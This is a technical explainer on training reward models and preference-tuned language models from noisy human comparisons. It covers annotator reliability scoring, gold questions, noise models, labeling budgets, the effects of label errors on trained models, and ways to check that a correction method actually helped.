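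A set of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that prefer $y_1$ equals the share of people who prefer it. In the minority example, two reward models with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would match exactly. A single model that always sides with the majority has a squared error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$ on each divided question.

Training requires several votes on each pair but not the voters' identities. The first reward model learns the vote shares. Each later model learns the error left by the earlier ones, and the method then readjusts all the weights. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, although finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general.

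On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four small reward models matched the votes better than any single model that predicts only a winner for each pair. The gains leveled off at about six models. The comparison omits a strong baseline, a single Bradley–Terry model, which can also represent an 80–20 split, with a margin of 1.39. The advantage of a set is that a developer can train a separate language model with each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a viewpoint, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

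Pairwise calibration doesn't remove the need for reliability scores. If everyone prefers response A but 20% of annotators click at random, the recorded split is 90 to 10, and a calibrated set gives 10% of its weight to a preference that nobody holds. A company should therefore use repeated or gold questions to remove random clickers before calibrating.

Removing extreme reward models can also bring back the original problem. Halpern and colleagues show how to drop models that disagree with people much more often than the best single model does. In the minority example, the majority's reward model disagrees with a random person on 10% of questions, and the minority's on 40%. A rule that drops any model with more than three times the lowest disagreement rate would remove the minority's model.

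A simpler approach is to ask which responses are acceptable instead of which is best. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one response, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer with majority support.

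That figure is weaker evidence of shared viewpoints than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-supported answer. The study does show that people often find several responses acceptable, which a forced choice can't record.

### One model still has to choose

A chatbot usually gives one answer, so its developer has to combine people's preferences somehow. One way is to choose an answer at random, in proportion to how many people prefer it, but this sometimes works badly. If 20% of people want a chatbot to answer a dangerous request, it shouldn't do so one time in five. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested questions.

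If the minority's labels are kept with equal weight, the majority's response still wins every divided question in the example, but by a margin of 1.39 instead of an unlimited one. The minority can change the result where the majority is split. If 55% of the majority prefers A and the whole minority prefers B, then B has 56% of the total. A flip model that ignores the minority would choose A.

Sincere answers can also be mistaken. Suppose 20% of annotators believe that antibiotics cure colds. They give the same answer every time, agree with one another and do well on gold questions about other subjects. They would pass the tests for care and sincerity, but a reward model should still not learn medicine from them. If 80% held the false belief instead, scoring annotators against the consensus would give low scores to those who were right. In both cases the company needs gold questions about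 medicine.

Many comparisons involve both fact and taste, which is another reason to split annotation into separate questions. A company can then weight each annotator's accuracy judgments by their results on gold questions about the subject, and their taste judgments by how consistently they answer repeated questions.

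## Choosing a method and checking that it helped

A dataset's contents rule out most methods, regardless of their accuracy. For example, a company can't score annotators without knowing which annotator made each judgment, or run Dawid–Skene on comparisons that only one person judged.

### A decision procedure

1. Check whether the data record who gave each label. If they don't, no one can calculate an ARM for a person. The remaining options are to estimate a separate reliability for each comparison or to predict errors from features such as length. A company that is still collecting labels should start recording identities, which costs almost nothing.

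2. If there are gold questions, use them to score each annotator, pull the scores toward the group average, and keep them fixed during training. This works even for people who have given few ordinary labels.

3. If there are no gold questions but at least three annotators share items, run Dawid–Skene. Then have an expert check some of the comparisons where a low-scoring annotator disagreed with the rest, in case the others share a bias.

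4. If there are neither gold questions nor shared items, joint estimation is the only way to score individuals, and it needs hundreds of labels from each. Even with 400 labels, the standard error of an $\eta_k$ of 0.9 is about 0.10 at a margin of 0.5. With far fewer, a single reliability for everyone is safer.

The next decision is where to use the scores. The flip model suits annotators who fail obvious gold questions, and the scale model suits those who fail only close ones. Loss weights are a reasonable first choice when several people judge the same or similar comparisons. If the scores barely differ, the plain loss is probably good enough.

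| Method | Data needed | Added compute | Settings to tune | Error it corrects | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping annotators | Identities and scores | None | Threshold | Carelessness | Removes dissenters or whole topics |
| Loss weights | Identities, scores, several people on similar comparisons | Almost none | Rule for turning scores into weights | Unequal reliability | Leaves margins too small |
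| Dawid–Skene labels | Identities, three or more people sharing items | Small, before training | Prior | Individual errors and leanings | Treats a shared mistake as the truth |
| Flip model | Identities and gold questions | Almost none | $\eta_k$ | Random reversals | Discounts correct labels when the reward model is wrong |
| rDPO | An overall flip rate | Almost none | Flip rate | Random reversals | Margins grow without limit |
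| Scale model | Identities, comparisons that link annotators | Small | Normalization | Mistakes on close pairs | Overrates people with a consistent bias |
| Joint estimation | Identities, hundreds of labels each | About 11% more training time in RE-PO | Starting reliability, update speed | Random reversals by some annotators | The majority's bias confirms itself |
| Reliability per comparison | Comparisons only | A first DPO run, then one formula per comparison on each pass | Cut, saturation weight | Isolated reversals of clear preferences | Misses reversals on close pairs |
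| Error prediction | Features of each pair, preferably trusted answers | A small second model | Features, early training | Errors that vary with the question | Learns the wrong pattern without trusted answers |

### What a label is worth

A company that can still buy labels also has to decide what to buy. In the flip model, a label from an annotator with a known reliability $\eta$ carries only part of the information in a clean label, meaning one from an annotator who never reports the opposite of their preference. If $p$ is the probability that the annotator picks the better response, the share is:

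$$\frac{(2\eta-1)^2\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{p(1-p)}, \qquad p = (1-\eta)+(2\eta-1)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

At a margin of zero, this simplifies to $(2\eta-1)^2$.

| Reliability $\eta$ | Share at a margin of 0 | Share at a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 81% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 2% |

Replacing an annotator whose $\eta$ is 0.6 with one whose $\eta$ is 0.8 is therefore worth as much as buying nine times as many labels from the first. If the replacement's $\eta$ is 0.9, the company could pay up to 16 times as much per label before the first annotator became better value.

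To see when gold questions pay for themselves, suppose a company has $6,000 and twenty annotators. A label costs $0.50, and an expert charges $5 to answer each gold question. Testing everyone on the same 50 questions costs $750, including the annotators' time. In one workforce, half the annotators have an $\eta$ of 0.9 and half have 0.6. In another, everyone has 0.75. The table shows how many clean labels the data is worth at a margin of zero.

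| Plan | Half 0.9, half 0.6 | All 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 12,000 labels and weight them equally | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Buy 10,000 labels, test everyone, weight the labels, buy 500 more from the best | 3,720 | 2,625 |
| Test everyone, then buy 10,500 labels from the best | 6,720 | 2,625 |

Testing first more than doubles the value of the data from the mixed workforce. If everyone is equally reliable, testing wastes an eighth of the budget. The company can limit that risk by testing a few people first and continuing only if their scores differ by more than chance would explain. The example also assumes that the best annotators have time to do all the work.

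Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many gold questions to use when people estimate quantities such as prices and some consistently guess too high or too low. If each person answers $\ell$ questions, of which $k$ are gold, the squared error of the final estimates is proportional to:

$$\frac{1}{\ell-k}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

The best number of gold questions, $k$, is close to $\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the total number of questions. That is about 20 of 400 questions, or 100 of 10,000. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a similar number for preference annotators, from a few tens to a hundred, although comparisons are a different kind of data. In theory, joint estimation needs fewer gold questions because it also uses the ordinary answers, but it can do badly when its assumptions are wrong, such as when annotators share a bias.

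### One label per comparison or several

A budget of 12,000 annotations, the size used in *Clean or Annotate* (2021), can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. With an $\eta$ of 0.8 and a margin of zero, the 12,000 single labels carry as much information as 4,320 clean labels. A majority vote of three keeps only 75% of the information in the separate votes, so the 4,000 majority labels are equivalent to 3,240 clean labels. Training on all three votes avoids that loss but still covers only a third as many examples.

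Experiments on image classification also favor single labels. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) used joint estimation to score workers, so each image needed only one label. When unlabeled images cost almost nothing, labeling as many as possible, once each, gave the best results. The paper's theory supports this only if workers' quality is above a threshold.

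If only one person labels each comparison, there is no way to measure agreement between annotators. A sensible compromise is to have several people judge a small shared set and one person judge each of the remaining comparisons.

Buying more labels helps less when their quality is poor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a starting set brought almost no improvement, while adding curated ones steadily improved the reward model. Labels from its trained annotators cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per comparison.

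A small trusted set can also show which kinds of examples have unreliable labels. *CleanRM* reports a test that kept clean labels for 5% of the training data and corrupted the rest at rates that varied between examples. On HelpSteer, $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, was −0.187 with plain training. It rose to 0.100 with a correction that used one overall error rate, and to 0.343 with a correction that estimated the error rate separately for each example.

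On another dataset, the benefit of more clean labels leveled off once they made up about 3% of the training data. The extra labels made little difference when 5% of the other labels were wrong and more when 15% were. But the best method that used no clean labels had already reached 0.286 on HelpSteer. The errors were also artificial, and each label rated a single response, so the gain could differ for human comparisons.

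### How label noise affects the trained model

The standard early measurement comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used them to create comparisons with known error rates. They then trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO to summarize posts or continue conversations, and used the same reward model to measure how often its responses beat those of the starting model.

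When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a 45% error rate, but at 50% it made the model worse than it was before training. Stronger regularization, which limits how far the model can change or how closely it can fit the data, generally did not help.

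Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped when errors fell mainly on close pairs. Keeping only pairs with a confidence above 0.8 removed more than half the data but still raised win rates. Filtering did not help with random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The researchers calculated confidence from the true reward, so a company that has to estimate it should expect a smaller benefit.

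More recent theory explains why models can tolerate so many random errors. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied a simplified language model that learns to separate two kinds of prompts. If the two kinds are distinct enough, the trained model's error stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to 50%. The required distance from 50% shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, so with 10,000 comparisons it is about one-seventh as large as with 100. When the two kinds overlap more, the model needs much more data.

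It also matters which pairs are mislabeled. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on Anthropic-HH with some of the labels reversed. The models learned almost nothing when the reversed labels were on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, but still learned most of what they otherwise would have when they were on the 30% with the largest margins. Gao and colleagues had found that the kind of error made little difference at a given error rate, but their errors on close pairs were random, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group.

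Estimates of the error rate in real data vary too much for a company to rely on a published figure. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for Anthropic-HH, while Yeh and colleagues had found low or no agreement for about 25% of the same dataset. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human comparisons contradicted the official reward 60% and 55% of the time on two versions of a simulated robot task. Careless clicking would give 50%, so these people may have been judging something other than what the official reward measured.

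### Errors that follow a pattern

Most methods in the table above assume that errors are random. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots with RIME, the method that filters labels by their loss, but made the label errors depend on what the robots were doing. The table below shows the average final reward over five runs with 30% of the labels wrong.

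| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Clips that differ greatly in joint force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Clips with close predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips with close predicted rewards | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Patterned errors did more harm than random ones on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but not on Walker. The standard deviations ranged from 70 to 194, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The largest drop, on HalfCheetah, came from errors on pairs that the reward model could barely separate. RIME keeps labels unless they strongly conflict with the reward model's predictions, so it is unlikely to remove such errors.

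Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't filter labels. RIME failed to be consistently the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result is clear evidence that filtering can be worse than not filtering.

The error rate alone is a poor guide to how much wrong labels harm learning. When a small AI model judged images of a pole-balancing task, 46% of its labels were wrong, but the system still learned, with a final reward of −201. With random errors at the same rate, the final reward was −2,237. The model's mistakes were mostly on images that looked alike, where the wrong choice made little difference.

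### Checking that the method helped

The company should test reward models on trusted comparisons that it hasn't used to estimate ARMs, train models or choose settings. If it uses the same comparisons to estimate ARMs and test the result, annotators who happened to match those answers get more influence, and the test is biased toward the model trained on their labels. The test set also has to be large enough to measure the difference between models. If two reward models disagree on 10% of test comparisons, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 comparisons and 0.5 points with 4,000.

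**Simple baselines.** The new method should beat uniform weights and label smoothing when all three are tuned with equal effort. Trying nine settings of the new method but only one of the baseline favors the new method. If chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of nine settings that have no real effect will score about 1.5 points above the baseline on average.

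**Shuffled scores.** The company can randomly reassign the ARMs among annotators and train again. This keeps the same set of weights but breaks the link between each score and its annotator. If the gain remains, it came from something else, such as a change in the effective learning rate. Swapping scores only between people with similar numbers of labels keeps the effective sample size about the same. If it made no difference which annotator had which score, the real scores would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 shuffled versions. With joint estimation, the company should shuffle the annotators' identities across comparisons before training, since the method would otherwise relearn the scores.

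**Planted errors.** The company can reverse a known share $q$ of some annotators' labels and check whether their estimated reliability falls by the right amount. The new reliability $\eta'$ should satisfy:

$$2\eta'-1 = (2\eta-1)(1-2q)$$

If each of an annotator's labels is reversed with probability $q = 0.2$, an estimated accuracy of 0.9 should fall to 0.74. This test doesn't require trusted answers. The errors should be planted in only a few annotators' labels, because planting them in everyone's also changes the reward model. Random reversals are the easiest errors to detect, so a second test should change some annotators' labels to always favor the longer response. Increasing the number of these annotators shows how large a biased group has to be before the method rates it as more reliable than everyone else.

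The company should report accuracy for each major topic and, for questions of taste, agreement with each group of annotators, because an overall gain can include a large loss on some comparisons. For example, an overall gain of 1 point could consist of a 2-point gain on 90% of the comparisons and an 8-point loss on the other 10%. That 10% might be all the legal questions, or all the comparisons on which a minority holds a different view.

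### Measures that can mislead

New labels from the same annotators are a poor test of whether a method helped, because they have the same biases as the training labels. Suppose Dan and Eve always choose the longer response, and Fay is right 90% of the time. A reward model that always prefers the longer response matches 86% of their labels on average, while a perfect reward model matches 70%.

Random errors in the test labels make real improvements look smaller. If 20% of the test labels are reversed, a true gain of 5 points in accuracy appears as a gain of 3.

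Accuracy can also stay almost the same while the reward model gets worse in other ways. When Wu reversed 10% of the training labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The smaller reward model's margins had halved once 16% of the labels were reversed, and the larger one's had halved at 33%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average on RewardBench fell only from 0.843 to 0.757 when half its training labels were random.

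The opposite can happen too. Reward models in *ResponseRank* (2025) were barely more accurate than standard ones, but simulated robots trained with them performed better. The company therefore has to test the final language model as well as the reward model.

The reward model's own scores are not evidence of success. Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. Even the model trained with half its labels reversed gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. A clean reward model scored those picks no better than random ones.

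A win rate from an AI judge can rise because responses got longer or closer to the judge's preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluation that controls for length. The wording of the prompt can also affect the judge's choice. When Wu pressed AI judges to abandon their choices, a median of 91% of the choices changed, so the prompt shouldn't contain hints about which response comes from the new method.

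The best final test is a blind comparison by people who represent the intended users and did not label the training data. Their explanations are a less useful check. In Wu's experiment, 50 people chose between responses and then explained their choices, but for 200 of the choices the page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the swaps and often praised the response they had rejected.

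### Using comparisons to improve demonstrations

If none of these methods passes the checks, the comparisons may be more useful elsewhere. Before preference training, developers usually train a language model to imitate example responses, called demonstrations. Ye and colleagues studied what happens when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. They used small language models to produce both for mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following, then trained larger models on this data.

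The larger models did better than the demonstrations they learned from, but DPO then added little or nothing. With a low $\beta$, they learned the errors in the comparisons. A high $\beta$ prevented this but kept them too close to the starting model to unlearn the mistakes copied from the demonstrations.

Iterative label refinement, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, uses comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead:

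1. Split the demonstrations in half and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it didn't train on, so that it can't repeat memorized mistakes.
3. Ask annotators to compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lost, starting with the most confident judgments and changing at most 15% of the dataset per round.
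5. Train a new model from the original pretrained model on the revised dataset, and repeat.

Even weak annotators can improve a set of demonstrations by choosing between old and new responses. Suppose in 100 cases only the new response is correct, and in another 100 only the old one is. An annotator who is right 60% of the time makes 60 good replacements and 40 bad ones, for a net gain of 20 correct demonstrations. Replacing responses without asking anyone made the models worse.

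Refinement improved the models more than DPO did on every task. It also did better in a study with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. Each method received 1,000 comparisons per round for two rounds. However, people could judge these everyday responses fairly well even in a hurry, so the study is weaker evidence about tasks that are too hard for them.

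When both demonstrations and comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary. Refinement can't remove a bias that most annotators share. For example, if most of them prefer longer responses, they would gradually replace short demonstrations with long ones. Annotator reliability metrics could still help a company decide whom to ask about each replacement.
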